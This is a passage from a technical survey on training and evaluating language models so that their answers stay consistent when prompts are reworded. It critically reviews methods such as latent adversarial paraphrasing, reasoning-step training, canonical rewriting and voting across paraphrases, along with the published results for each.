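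The evidence for that is modest. Fu and Barez gave Llama-2-13b-chat 100 requests, each with ten paraphrases, and found a rank correlation of 0.36 between how far the worst paraphrase was from the original and how much it reduced the quality of the response. They also found that the worst paraphrase was farther from the original than two paraphrases typically were from each other. But GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases, so they may resemble one another more than any of them resembles the original. A fairer test would compare the worst paraphrase's distance from the original with the other nine paraphrases' distances from it.

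The improvements were also small. The main measure was how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's response to one from GPT-4. On Llama-3-8b, LAP raised this rate for the worst paraphrase from 1.44% with ordinary fine-tuning to 1.99%, while the rate for the best paraphrase was 49.79%. Another table in the paper gives LAP's worst-case rate on the same model as 4.98%, and the gap between the two LAP figures is several times the gain over ordinary fine-tuning. The largest improvement, about 4 points, was on Llama-2-13b, which the researchers tested on only 40 requests.

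### Whether a shift is a paraphrase

Nearly all bounded shifts in hidden states match no text, because there are infinitely many possible shifts but only finitely many prompts of a given length. Many paraphrases also match no shift, because LAP changes the hidden states at the positions of the original tokens, and a paraphrase with more or fewer tokens has a different number of positions.

LAP's limit on the loss doesn't guarantee that a shift preserves the problem's meaning either. The reference answer only has to remain about as probable as before, so a shift that turned the cake problem into "What is 2 × 5?" could satisfy the limit.

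The limit also excludes the most important paraphrases to train on, which are valid rewrites that make the model fail. These rewrites sharply raise the loss on the right answer. The researchers tested values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.10, so a shift that exactly reproduced such a rewrite would exceed the limit. Training on other shifts may still make the model more stable in general, but LAP doesn't train it on the worst paraphrases.

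A guarantee would need much more. Let $h(q)$ be the hidden states for prompt $q$, and suppose that some way of aligning prompts of different lengths makes distances between them meaningful. The first requirement is a definition of $R(q)$ and a proof that every rewrite in it falls within the permitted region:

$$\|h(q')-h(q)\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }q'\in R(q)$$

The second is a proof that the model gives the right answer everywhere in that region. A gradient search can't provide this because it may miss the worst point, so the highest loss it finds is only a lower bound on the maximum. The third is that the region contains no edit that changes the correct answer. Otherwise the guarantee would require excessive invariance, as with the digit classifier that provably kept its label after the digit had changed. Training also changes the layers that produce $h$, so all of this would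 have to hold for the finished model, not only the initial one.

For a reasoning model, the proof would also have to track how a shift affects thousands of generated tokens, each of which becomes input for the next. A developer could instead verify that the answer stays the same across a finite list of rewrites by running every one at temperature zero on hardware that gives repeatable results. But a question with 20 replaceable words and three choices for each has $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, versions.

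## Training the reasoning steps as well as the answer

A model can reach the same answer by a sound method when a prompt is worded one way and by a faulty method when it is worded another way. Penalizing the model for giving different answers won't correct this, so some researchers try to train the reasoning steps as well.

### What counts as the same reasoning

There are at least three ways to get 10 helpers in the cake problem.

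| Method | Working for 3 hours | Answer for 3 hours | Answer for 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per helper | 20/6 + 700/105 | 10 | 5 |
| Total hours of work | (20/2 + 700/35)/3 | 10 | 5 |
| Faulty: forgets the small cakes and the time limit | 20/2 | 10 | 10 |

If a model uses the output method for one wording and the faulty method for another, it gives the same answer but its reasoning changes from sound to faulty. If it switches between the output method and the hours method, its steps look different but both solutions are sound.

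Let $c(q)$ be the chain of thought that a model writes for question $q$, and let $s(c)$ be what is left of the chain after removing everything that shouldn't matter. Invariance of reasoning then means

$$s(c(q')) = s(c(q))\ \text{ for every } q' \in R(q)$$

Invariance of reasoning depends on what $s$ keeps. If $s$ keeps every word, a model that samples its output will usually fail to be invariant even when it gets the same prompt twice. If $s$ keeps only the final answer, invariance of reasoning is the same as invariance of the answer.

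One choice between these extremes is to treat the chain as a formula. With $L$ large cakes, $S$ small cakes and $h$ hours, the two sound methods are the same function:

$$\frac{L}{2h}+\frac{S}{35h}=\frac{1}{h}\Big(\frac{L}{2}+\frac{S}{35}\Big)$$

The faulty method, $L/2$, gives the right answer here only by coincidence. Changing the numbers exposes the error, but rewording the question doesn't. This criterion works for arithmetic but is hard to apply to a proof or a question about a passage.

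For some problems, a program can check a structure that the model has to find to reach its answer. *GRAIN* (2026) describes a method for problems about networks, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of places. The names and story in the problem vary while the network stays the same. Training rewards the model for recovering the network as well as for solving the task, so the reward depends partly on whether the model read the problem correctly.

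Latent reasoning models do their intermediate work in hidden states instead of written steps. *Invariant Reasoning Directions in Latent Trajectories of Language Models* (Malarkkan, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) looks for stable directions in those states instead of comparing text.

### Targeted Alternation Training

Arraf, Guy and Radinsky (*Learning Rewrite-Invariant Reasoning with Targeted Alternation Training*, ICML 2026) look for the step at which a solution goes wrong. They sample 12 solutions, two to the original question and two to each of five accepted rewrites. They then split the solutions into steps, label each step with its operation and variables, and merge matching steps into a graph.

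For the cake problem, a small graph might contain these five states.

| State | What the model has written | States that follow | Can a correct answer still follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A helper makes 6 large cakes or 105 small ones in 3 hours | B | yes |
| B | The large cakes need 3.3 helpers and the small ones 6.7 | C or D | yes |
| C | 3.3 + 6.7 = 10 | correct ending | yes |
| D | The same helpers can make both, so round up the larger number to 7 | wrong ending | no |
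| E | The large cakes alone need 20/2 = 10 helpers | A, after the model notices that it forgot the 3 hours | yes |

To fill in the last column, the method starts at the correct endings and follows the arrows backward. Every state it reaches is recoverable, and the others are irrecoverable. State E contains a mistake but is recoverable because a sampled solution corrected it. If $E_q$ is the set of arrows in the graph, the solution boundary cut is

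$$E_{\text{SBC}}=\{(u,v)\in E_q : u \text{ is recoverable and } v \text{ is not}\}$$

Here it contains only the arrow from B to D. A second model learns which crossings recur for the model being trained, and the researchers turn the ones it is most confident about into training examples. Predictors that use the structure of the graph identified recurring crossings better than logistic regression did. The best scored between 76.9 and 83.8, depending on the model being trained, while logistic regression scored between 69.9 and 72.3.

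The method sensibly allows different routes to the answer, but its labels have two weaknesses. First, "irrecoverable" only means that no sampled solution recovered. If a model corrects itself from state D half the time, and two of the 12 solutions pass through D, there is a 25% chance that neither recovers and the method mislabels D. Second, a faulty solution that happens to give the answer 10 counts as correct, because the method tests whether the reasoning can still reach the right answer, not whether the steps are sound.

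For open models, the researchers train on the examples with direct preference optimization (DPO). Each DPO example has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. If $P_\theta$ is the model under training and $P_0$ is a frozen copy from before training, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{P_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

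where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss falls as the gap between the two responses widens. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. In the cake example, a pair could contain a solution that goes from B to C and another that goes from B to D. Supervised fine-tuning would use only the good solution. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2025), in *PORT*, had already used preference optimization on chain-of-thought steps to improve mathematical reasoning, though not to deal with rewording.

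### Its results

Arraf and colleagues tested four models on Big-MATH, MMLU-Pro and DROP (questions about passages, many of them numerical). They left each benchmark out of training in turn and used it for testing. The table gives average accuracy over the three benchmarks. The poster for the paper doesn't define its baselines, but the names suggest that "random" uses randomly chosen rewrites and "positive" uses good examples without bad ones for contrast.

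| Model | Before training (%) | Random (%) | Positive (%) | Targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 53.6 | 53.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| Phi-4 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.8 | 67.0 | 70.1 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76.5 | 77.9 | 79.5 | 81.6 |

In a separate test on GPT-4.1-mini, training without the rewrites left the average at 76.5%. Together with the weak results for random rewrites, this is good evidence that the choice of examples mattered. The gains also carried over to a benchmark outside the training data, whereas those from PPCL and CoIN, the penalties on outputs and hidden states, did not carry over to new tasks. The gains from training with the rewrites were 4 to 9 points on Big-MATH and DROP but only 1 to 2 on MMLU-Pro.

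These accuracy gains could come from better problem solving in general. The poster includes no flip rate or worst-case accuracy, although according to the paper's lay summary, the models also became more consistent under harmless rewrites. None of the four models is a reasoning model.

The evidence for reasoning models is a single result for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which received 200 examples in the prompt instead of training. The abstract of *Learning Rewrite-Invariant Reasoning with Targeted Alternation Training* reports that GPT-5.2's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, rose from 35.4% to 38.1% at the "xhigh" reasoning setting. That would be about 68 more correct answers on the full set of 2,500 questions, which is probably more than sampling noise.

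The cause of the gain is less clear. Neither the abstract nor the poster mentions a control with 200 ordinary solved problems. Such examples can help for reasons unrelated to rewording, for instance by showing how detailed a solution should be. The test on GPT-4.1-mini can't replace this control because it involved training a different model. Without a result from this control, the gain shows that these 200 examples helped GPT-5.2, but not that they helped because they targeted its weak points.

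### One program for six questions

In *CC-LEARN*, Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) treat reasoning as a function more directly. They start with a question such as "Are Control Room and Meeting Resistance both documentary films that involve Iraq?" and replace the details with placeholders for the two films, the type of documentary and the country. Llama 3.3 70B then fills in the template with five other sets of details. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder-Instruct, is given only the template and has to write one short program that answers all six questions.

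The program can use loops and conditions, but it must get its facts from a second model, one simple lookup at a time. For the films, it might look up whether each is a documentary and whether each involves the country, then return "yes" if all the answers are yes. The second model should refuse any lookup that needs several steps, so that the program can't send it the whole question.

The researchers train the first model with GRPO, using the reward

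$$R = 0.2\,n_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{lookup}} - 0.1\,n_{\text{refused}}$$

Here $n_{\text{correct}}$ is how many of the six questions the program gets right, and $n_{\text{refused}}$ is how many involve a refused lookup. $R_{\text{lookup}}$ is −0.6 for a program with no lookups, 0 for one lookup and 0.6 for two or more. In the cohort version, the program earns the accuracy part only if it gets at least four questions right. A program with three right answers, several lookups and no refusals therefore earns 1.2 in the ordinary version and 0.6 in the cohort version.

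The table averages the results over five question-answering benchmarks, with 500 groups of questions from each.

| Training | At least 4 of 6 right (%) | At least 5 of 6 right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 18.2 |
| Imitating 500 correct programs | 28.8 | 19.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, original questions only | 32.2 | 22.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, all six questions, ordinary reward | 33.4 | 23.0 |
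| Reinforcement learning, all six questions, cohort reward | 33.7 | 23.5 |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped, but training on the original questions alone, without the similar ones, produced 4.0 of the 5.3 points gained in the last column. The cohort reward added only about half a point over the ordinary reward, and the margins of error on each benchmark are 2 to 4 points, so there is little evidence that rewarding success across the whole group matters. However, annotators preferred the cohort model's programs in 47 of 100 comparisons, against 30 for the ordinary reward model's and 23 for the imitation model's.

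Missing facts may have limited the scores more than inconsistent reasoning did. When Ye and colleagues used a 32B model for the lookups in both training and testing, the average for at least four right answers rose from 33.7% to 39.8%, about as much as all the training had added. The lookup model was also too strict. It refused 72% of multi-step questions, as intended, but also 46% of a set of simple factual questions. In a human check of 150 generated questions, 8% had the wrong reference answer, so a sound program would sometimes lose reward.

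CC-Learn also doesn't test rewording, because its six questions have different facts and can have different answers. They are closer to the meaning-changing edits used to test responsiveness. The model never receives the questions in their original words, so an error caused by odd wording would happen earlier, when another model writes the template.

### Updates that agree across subjects

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) compares the changes that several questions would make to the model during training, whereas *CC-LEARN* compares the results of one program on several questions. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, reduced reasoning problems to their logical structure and wrote a version of each in mathematics, medicine, law and science. It also wrote the solutions that the smaller model, Llama 2 7B, learned to imitate.

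Each version of a problem has its own gradient. The method assumes that parameters involved in the logic will have similar gradients in all four subjects, while those involved in superficial cues will not. If $\bar g_d$ is the average gradient for parameter $d$ and $V_d$ is its variance across the subjects, the update uses

$$g_d = \bar g_d\, e^{-\tau V_d}$$

with $\tau=0.5$. The exponential factor, called the mask, is 1 when the subjects agree exactly and approaches 0 as they diverge.

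| Gradients in the four subjects | Average | Variance | Mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5, 1, 5, 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.135 | 0.41 |
| 4, −2, 3, −1 | 1 | 6.5 | 0.039 | 0.04 |

In the middle row, the gradients for all four subjects point in the same direction, but the mask removes most of the update because their sizes differ. Prompt-TIES, which Sadrieh used for conflicts between templates, would have averaged most of these gradients as usual.

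The formula also depends on the scale of the gradients. One of the matrices that the method adapts in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 × 4,096 entries. If its gradient has length 1, a typical entry is about 0.0002, and the variance is so small that the mask is practically 1 everywhere. The published algorithm has no rescaling step, so the mask could have the effect that Cheng and colleagues report only if the gradients were unusually large or their code rescaled them.

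The next table gives accuracy on material outside the training subjects or distribution. ARB contains graduate-level problems, and LogiQA 2.0 and ReClor test logical reasoning.

| Training | ARB (%) | LogiQA 2.0 (%) | ReClor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 |
| Four subjects, no mask | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| Four subjects with mask | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 |

About two-thirds of the improvement comes from the varied examples and one-third from the mask. Varied examples also account for most of the gain in multi-template training. Letting versions of one problem appear in both the training and test data raised accuracy by about 10 points, so any benchmark built from rewrites should keep all versions of a problem on the same side of that split.

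There are two reasons to wait for an independent replication. First, the scores are surprisingly high for a 2023 model that solved under 3% of MATH problems in Meta's own tests. On a test based on MATH, it reached 71.6% with the method and 58.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. Second, the effects of removing components are more uniform than real measurements would normally be. Replacing the smooth mask with an all-or-nothing one lowered scores by exactly 2.1 points on each of the three benchmarks, and pairing unrelated problems lowered them by exactly 5.8 on each, although the full method's scores varied by about half a point between training runs.

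The paper's proof that the mask improves generalization assumes that a model's parameters divide cleanly into logical and superficial ones. Cheng and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in a large language model but argue that a smooth mask should tolerate some mixing.

### Where the answers diverge inside the model

If rewording always disrupted the same part of a model, developers could repair that part without retraining the rest. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) looked for such a part in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took 677 problems from GSM8K and changed either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, for example from "\$5" to "5 dollars". A flip is a pair of original and altered problems in which the model solved only the original.

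A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally predicts the next token from the output of the last one. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final calculation to the output of an earlier layer to show which token would rank highest there. They recorded the first layer at which the top token differed between the original and altered prompts. They also tried activation patching, which copies hidden states from the run on the original prompt into the run on the altered one, to see whether this restored the right answer.

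| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | First different layer, flips | First different layer, other pairs | Flips repaired by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 27.3% | 63.1% | 9.1 | 11.6 | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 23.5% | 43.8% | 13.0 | 14.7 | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 18.2% | 39.6% | 17.2 | 19.5 | 0 of 60 |

The flip rates are surprisingly high for such small changes, and grading could be part of the cause. A model given a prompt containing "5 dollars" may answer "18 dollars", which a grading program that accepts only "18" would mark wrong.

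In all three models, the flipped pairs diverged about two layers earlier on average, but the ranges overlap so much that the layer of divergence poorly predicts which answers will flip. The researchers' index, which measures how often the difference grows from one layer to the next, did better on two of the models. At its best, it would rank a random flip above a random non-flip 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

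The patching results differ sharply between models. Han and colleagues conclude that failures are localized in Llama and spread out in the other two. Patching is hard to interpret here, however, because "\$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens, so there is no obvious match between positions in the two prompts. They also tried switching off one component of one layer at a time. This restored the right answer for 29 of Qwen's 60 flips in at least one layer, even though patching restored none. With 28 layers to try, some of those answers may have changed back by chance.

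Repairs worked poorly even in Llama. The best method added the average difference between hidden states for original and altered prompts. It fixed 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. Adding a random shift of the same size would be a useful control, since almost any disturbance can change some answers, as added whitespace did in BenchDrift.

These experiments examine the model only at the position of the answer. By then the model has written its solution, and the two solutions may have diverged many steps earlier. The results are therefore evidence against a single weak spot shared by all models, but they don't identify the first wrong step in the reasoning, which the solution boundary cut is meant to find.

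### Whether the written steps drive the answer

Training the steps makes sense only if the model uses them to reach its answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. If it isn't faithful, the model could learn to write matching steps for two wordings of a prompt and still get its answers some other way.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested this on 16 models. They asked each model to solve a problem step by step, deleted one sentence from the response, and asked for the answer again with the original question and the remaining sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also supplied the question with only one of the sentences. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that recover the answer in this test. Their overall score is

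$$\text{necessity}\times(1-\text{sufficiency})$$

The table shows results for GSM8K and for a task that asks whether a film review is positive or negative.

| Model | Necessity, mathematics (%) | Sufficiency, mathematics (%) | Necessity, reviews (%) | Sufficiency, reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8 | 88.7 | 14.8 | 91.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 | 16.5 | 79.5 |
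| Grok-4, reasoning | 15.7 | 83.1 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 91.3 | 5.7 | 39.8 | 44.3 |
| o4-mini | 87.5 | 1.7 | 88.3 | 1.6 |

The researchers call a chain decorative if it neither improves accuracy nor contains necessary steps, and scaffolding if it improves accuracy but no particular step matters. They found what they consider consistently genuine reasoning only in o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models, and they credit reinforcement learning for it.

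The figures for o4-mini don't support this. Each review is either positive or negative, so guessing would recover the original answer about half the time. Given the whole review and one sentence of its own analysis, o4-mini recovered it only 1.6% of the time. It is much more likely that most of its responses contained no readable answer than that it chose the opposite answer almost every time. A limit on output length could cause this, because a reasoning model can reach the limit during hidden reasoning, before it writes anything visible. Missing answers would raise necessity and lower sufficiency, which is the pattern that counts as genuine reasoning here.

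Kimi-K2.5 has a similar problem. Its accuracy on reviews was 3% when it had to answer directly, again far below chance. Basu and Chakraborty tried three formats for the direct prompt and ruled out a formatting error, but a length limit would affect all three.

The claim about reinforcement learning is also partly circular. xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4, so the paper places the model's reasoning mode among those without such training because of how it behaved in the test. The paper also cites a 2026 study, *RFEval*, in which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

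Low necessity is a more credible measurement, because a missing answer can't count as an unchanged one, but it doesn't show that the reasoning chain had no effect on the original answer. Suppose a model deletes "a helper makes 6 large cakes in 3 hours" from its solution to the cake problem. The next line still contains 20/6, and the question is still in the prompt, so the model can easily reach 10 again. The deleted line may nevertheless have been essential when the model first wrote the solution.

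Basu and Chakraborty respond that this much redundancy is implausible. They calculate that a necessity of 0.1% would require about 1,000 independent routes to the answer. But two complete routes in a chain are enough to make necessity zero, because deleting any one sentence leaves at least one of them intact.

The measure also conflicts with robustness. The strongest models tested by von Recum and colleagues could repair a wrong step. This ability is useful, but by this measure a model that repairs steps well would seem not to be using its reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty propose a training method that rewards a model when deleting a step changes its answer. This could make the answer depend more on the written steps, but it could also teach the model not to repair a gap.

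Accuracy fell when von Recum and colleagues paraphrased unfinished chains of thought, which is better evidence that written steps influence answers. How much an answer depends on the steps probably varies with the task, since a short review can be judged without written steps but a long calculation is hard to do without them.

Models such as o4-mini pose a further difficulty because the company hides their chain of thought. Deleting sentences from the visible response tests the explanation the user sees, which may be a reconstruction of the hidden reasoning. The programs in *CC-LEARN* avoid this problem because a computer runs them and their output is the answer.

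## Putting the question into a standard form first

A system can also deal with wording before it starts to solve the problem. Suppose a converter $c$ turns every wording of a question into one standard form, and the solver $s$ receives only that form. The system's answer to a prompt $x$ is then $f(x)=s(c(x))$. If $c(q')=c(q)$ for every meaning-preserving rewrite $q'$ in $R(q)$, then

$$f(q')=s(c(q'))=s(c(q))=f(q)$$

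so the answer can't depend on the wording. This holds for any solver, however sensitive it is to wording. If the solver samples its answers, every wording leads to the same distribution of answers.

### The difficulty moves into the converter

The guarantee covers invariance but not correctness. A converter that turns every question into "What is 2 × 5?" also meets the condition. A useful converter must also keep questions with different answers apart. If $c(q'')=c(q)$ but $a(q'')\neq a(q)$, the solver gets the same input for both questions, so no single answer can be right for both. To meet both requirements, a converter would have to recognize when two prompts are rewordings of the same question, which is most of what made the original problem hard.

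In practice the converter is usually another language model, and wording affects it too. Let $e_j$ be its error rate on wording $j$, and let $p$ be the solver's accuracy on correct standard forms. If a wrong form never leads to the right answer, accuracy on wording $j$ is $(1-e_j)\,p$, and two wordings differ by

$$(e_2-e_1)\,p$$

If conversion to the standard form has an error rate of 2% on one wording and 10% on another, a solver that is right 95% of the time has an accuracy of 93.1% on the first and 85.5% on the second. A better solver can't close this gap. A reasoning model that has the original prompt can reread the question when something looks wrong, but a solver that has only the standard form can't.

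Conversion can fail even when there are few standard forms to choose from. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a simulated robot. Each set of tasks has ten instructions, and developers had trained the models on one fixed wording of each. In one set, matching reworded instructions to the nearest original failed for a quarter of the rewrites that changed sentence structure. Some of these rewrites may have changed the task itself, since one of the researchers judged that 78 of the study's 240 paraphrases did.

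### One problem in three forms

Zhou and colleagues give a word problem in which Jenna has four roommates and the electricity bill is \$100 a month. The problem asks how much each roommate pays in a year if they split the bill equally. The expected answer is \$240, because five people share \$1,200. GPT-3.5-turbo answered \$300, the share for four people, in 80% of its attempts. In a paraphrase where Jenna shares an apartment with four other people, 95% of its answers were right.

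The table shows three kinds of standard form for this problem. In the template, $r$ is the number of roommates and $b$ is the monthly bill.

| Standard form | Expected reading | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plain restatement | Five people split a \$100 monthly bill equally. What does one person pay in a year? | Four people split a \$100 monthly bill equally. What does one person pay in a year? |
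| Abstract template | $12b/(r+1)$ | $12b/r$ |
| Formal statement | If $5x=12\cdot100$, then $x=240$ | If $4x=12\cdot100$, then $x=300$ |

A plain restatement is the easiest form to produce, but it isn't really standard, because a model will often restate two wordings as two different sentences. Algebra software can make templates more standard by simplifying $12b/(r+1)$ and $12\cdot b/(1+r)$ to the same expression. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm the formal statement, but it only checks that the answer follows from the equation. It would accept the statement in either column, because both are true, even if the equation doesn't match the question.

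The original wording is also slightly ambiguous, since "they" could mean only the roommates. A converter has to choose one reading, and the question it passes to the solver doesn't show that there was another.

### Restating the question

Zhou and colleagues tested plain restatement directly by having GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase each problem once, then drawing 40 answers to the paraphrase alone and taking the most common one. Accuracy was 3.5 to 4.4 points lower than with 40 answers to the original on all four of their mathematics benchmarks. Restating a problem in the model's own words therefore did not make it easier for the model to solve, and the extra step added another chance to make a mistake.

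*RoParQ* makes restatement part of training. Its prompt tells the model to restate a multiple-choice question, write a paraphrase, and use the paraphrase to check that the same option is still correct. The researcher fine-tuned three small models to respond this way. The questions came from existing benchmarks of general knowledge and mathematics, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded every question once.

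The consistency score is based on the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average of these deviations over all the questions. The table shows the scores converted back to average deviations, in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Model and subject | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Deviation before | Deviation after |
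|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1 | 79.8 | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7 | 73.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2 | 82.1 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8 | 68.5 | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4 | 40.5 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2 | 95.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases. The exception was Mistral in mathematics, which became less consistent but more accurate. Llama became more consistent in mathematics, but its accuracy fell.

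Llama's large improvements in consistency are partly a result of how *RoParQ* selected its questions. It kept a question only if this same Llama model answered it correctly in every order of the options for only one or two of its three wordings. Almost any change to a model would make it look more consistent on questions chosen for its inconsistency. Mistral and Qwen3, which were not used to select the questions, improved much less.

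The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the fine-tuned models received the prompt that asks for a paraphrase while the original models received an ordinary one. Giving the paraphrase prompt to the original models would have shown how much of the gain came from the prompt alone.

The required response contains only one answer, so there is no separate answer to the paraphrase to compare with the first. On general-knowledge questions, the answer comes before the reasoning. The original wording also stays in the prompt, so the model can use it if the paraphrase is wrong. But that wording can still influence the answer, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

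### Replacing numbers with symbols

*AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) trains small models to write abstract solutions. Llama 3.3 70B first replaces the numbers in a problem with symbols, so that in one example Jenna has [in0] roommates and the monthly bill is [in1]. The trained model then writes a solution with formulas such as out0 = in0 + 1. A simple program extracts the formulas, and the equation solver SymPy puts the numbers back and calculates the answer.

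The training examples were worked solutions to GSM8K problems that Llama 3.3 70B had rewritten in symbols. The researchers kept only those whose formulas gave the right answer. After supervised fine-tuning, they used GRPO with two rewards. One is a fixed amount for a correct final answer. The other measures how close the model's list of formulas, $\tilde A$, is to the reference list, $A$:

$$r_{\max}\left(1-\frac{\text{edit distance}(\tilde A,A)}{\max(|\tilde A|,|A|)}\right)$$

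The edit distance is the smallest number of symbol insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. It gives partial credit for a nearly correct template, but can penalize a valid solution that uses a different method from the reference.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on GSM-Plus, which has several altered versions of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. SyReLM is an earlier method that trains a model to write formal expressions for a solver.

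| Method | Original (%) | Changed numbers (%) | Rephrased (%) | Irrelevant condition added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, eight examples | 91.8 | 84.1 | 90.5 | 76.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions | 93.4 | 86.0 | 90.4 | 81.5 |
| Writing a program, eight examples | 87.6 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 75.1 |
| SyReLM | 88.6 | 84.4 | 88.6 | 76.0 |
| AbstRaL | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 82.3 |

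AbstRaL's accuracy was almost identical on the original problems and on those with changed numbers, as the guarantee implies, because the two are nearly the same input once symbols replace the numbers. The guarantee doesn't cover rephrasing, because the rest of the wording stays in the prompt. On rephrased problems, AbstRaL did no better than ordinary chain of thought, but there was little to gain, since rephrasing lowered the ordinary method's accuracy by only 1.3 points. On Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model, AbstRaL raised accuracy on rephrased problems from 43.6% to 46.3%, but raised accuracy on the originals by more.

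On the larger model, abstraction also lowered accuracy on the original problems by 2.6 points compared with ordinary chain of thought. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the larger models may do better with ordinary methods because they saw the test problems in training. Abstraction might also introduce errors.

Other tests show that the translation is the hard part. When the 7B model was trained to write the formulas directly, without explaining them in words, its accuracy on the original problems fell from 89.2% to 70.7%. Without reinforcement learning, accuracy was 82.3%. But when the model did the work of all the outside tools itself, including the calculations, it still reached 88.9%.

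### Translating the question into a formal statement

Of the methods in the table, writing a program and SyReLM come closest to full formal translation. Their accuracy hardly changed when the problems were rephrased, but it was lower than ordinary chain of thought's on both the original and the rephrased problems.

The one result for a strong reasoning model comes from *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), which tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on 50 problems of International Mathematical Olympiad difficulty, taking a vote over eight attempts at each. A prompt that made the model write equations before any code scored 39 in a single run. The ordinary prompt averaged 39.3 over 21 runs, with scores from 34 to 42. One run can't rule out a small benefit or loss. The model also still had the original question, so the result doesn't show how well a solver would do with only the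 formal version.

Formal statements make some translation errors easier to find. A system could translate two wordings of a question separately and have software test whether the results are equivalent. If one wording gives $5x=1200$ and the other gives $4x=1200$, at least one translation is wrong or the question is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence that the translations are correct, because both could contain the same misreading. When the right answer is known, developers can also discard translations that lead to a different one, as Gao and colleagues did with their training examples. This check still misses faulty formulas that happen to give the right number.

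### Voting over several wordings

A system can avoid choosing one standard form by solving several paraphrases of a question and returning the most common answer. Zhou and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as an extension of self-consistency, which samples several answers to one prompt and votes on them. To compare the two methods fairly, they drew 40 answers per question with each. Using eight paraphrases with five answers each raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 76.3% to 79.3% on GSM8K and by 0.5 to 2.8 points on the other three benchmarks.

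They also report much larger gains on "hard" problems, those with a solve rate of 50% or less in the original wording. On GSM8K, accuracy on these rose from 24.5% to 39.4%. Hard problems made up 31.3% of the total, so this gain alone should have raised overall accuracy by 4.7 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 3.0 points, so accuracy on the other problems fell. Part of the gain on hard problems comes from selecting them for their low solve rate in the original wording.

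Whether a vote succeeds on a given problem depends on the average of the answers' probabilities. Let $p_j(a)$ be the probability of answer $a$ in wording $j$. With $K$ wordings and many samples of each, the winner is the answer with the highest value of

$$\bar p(a)=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j(a)$$

For the electricity problem, 40 answers to the original wording would include about 32 votes for 300, and sampling more answers would not change the winner. If 20 of the 40 answers came from the clearer paraphrase instead, 240 would get at least 19 votes and 300 at most 17, so the right answer, 240, would win. But if there were four wordings with ten answers each, and three of them led to the same misreading as the original, 300 would win with about 24 votes, and 240 would get at most 16.

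Li, Tan and colleagues write the same distinction as a formula for averaging. Suppose the response to wording $k$ is the correct response $a^*$ plus a systematic error $b_k$ and a random error $\varepsilon_k$ that averages zero. If the random errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average $\bar A$ is

$$\mathbb E\,\|\bar A-a^*\|^2=\Big\|\frac1K\sum_k b_k\Big\|^2+\frac1{K^2}\sum_k\mathbb E\,\|\varepsilon_k\|^2$$

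The random part shrinks as $K$ grows. The systematic part shrinks only if the errors of different wordings point in different directions and cancel.

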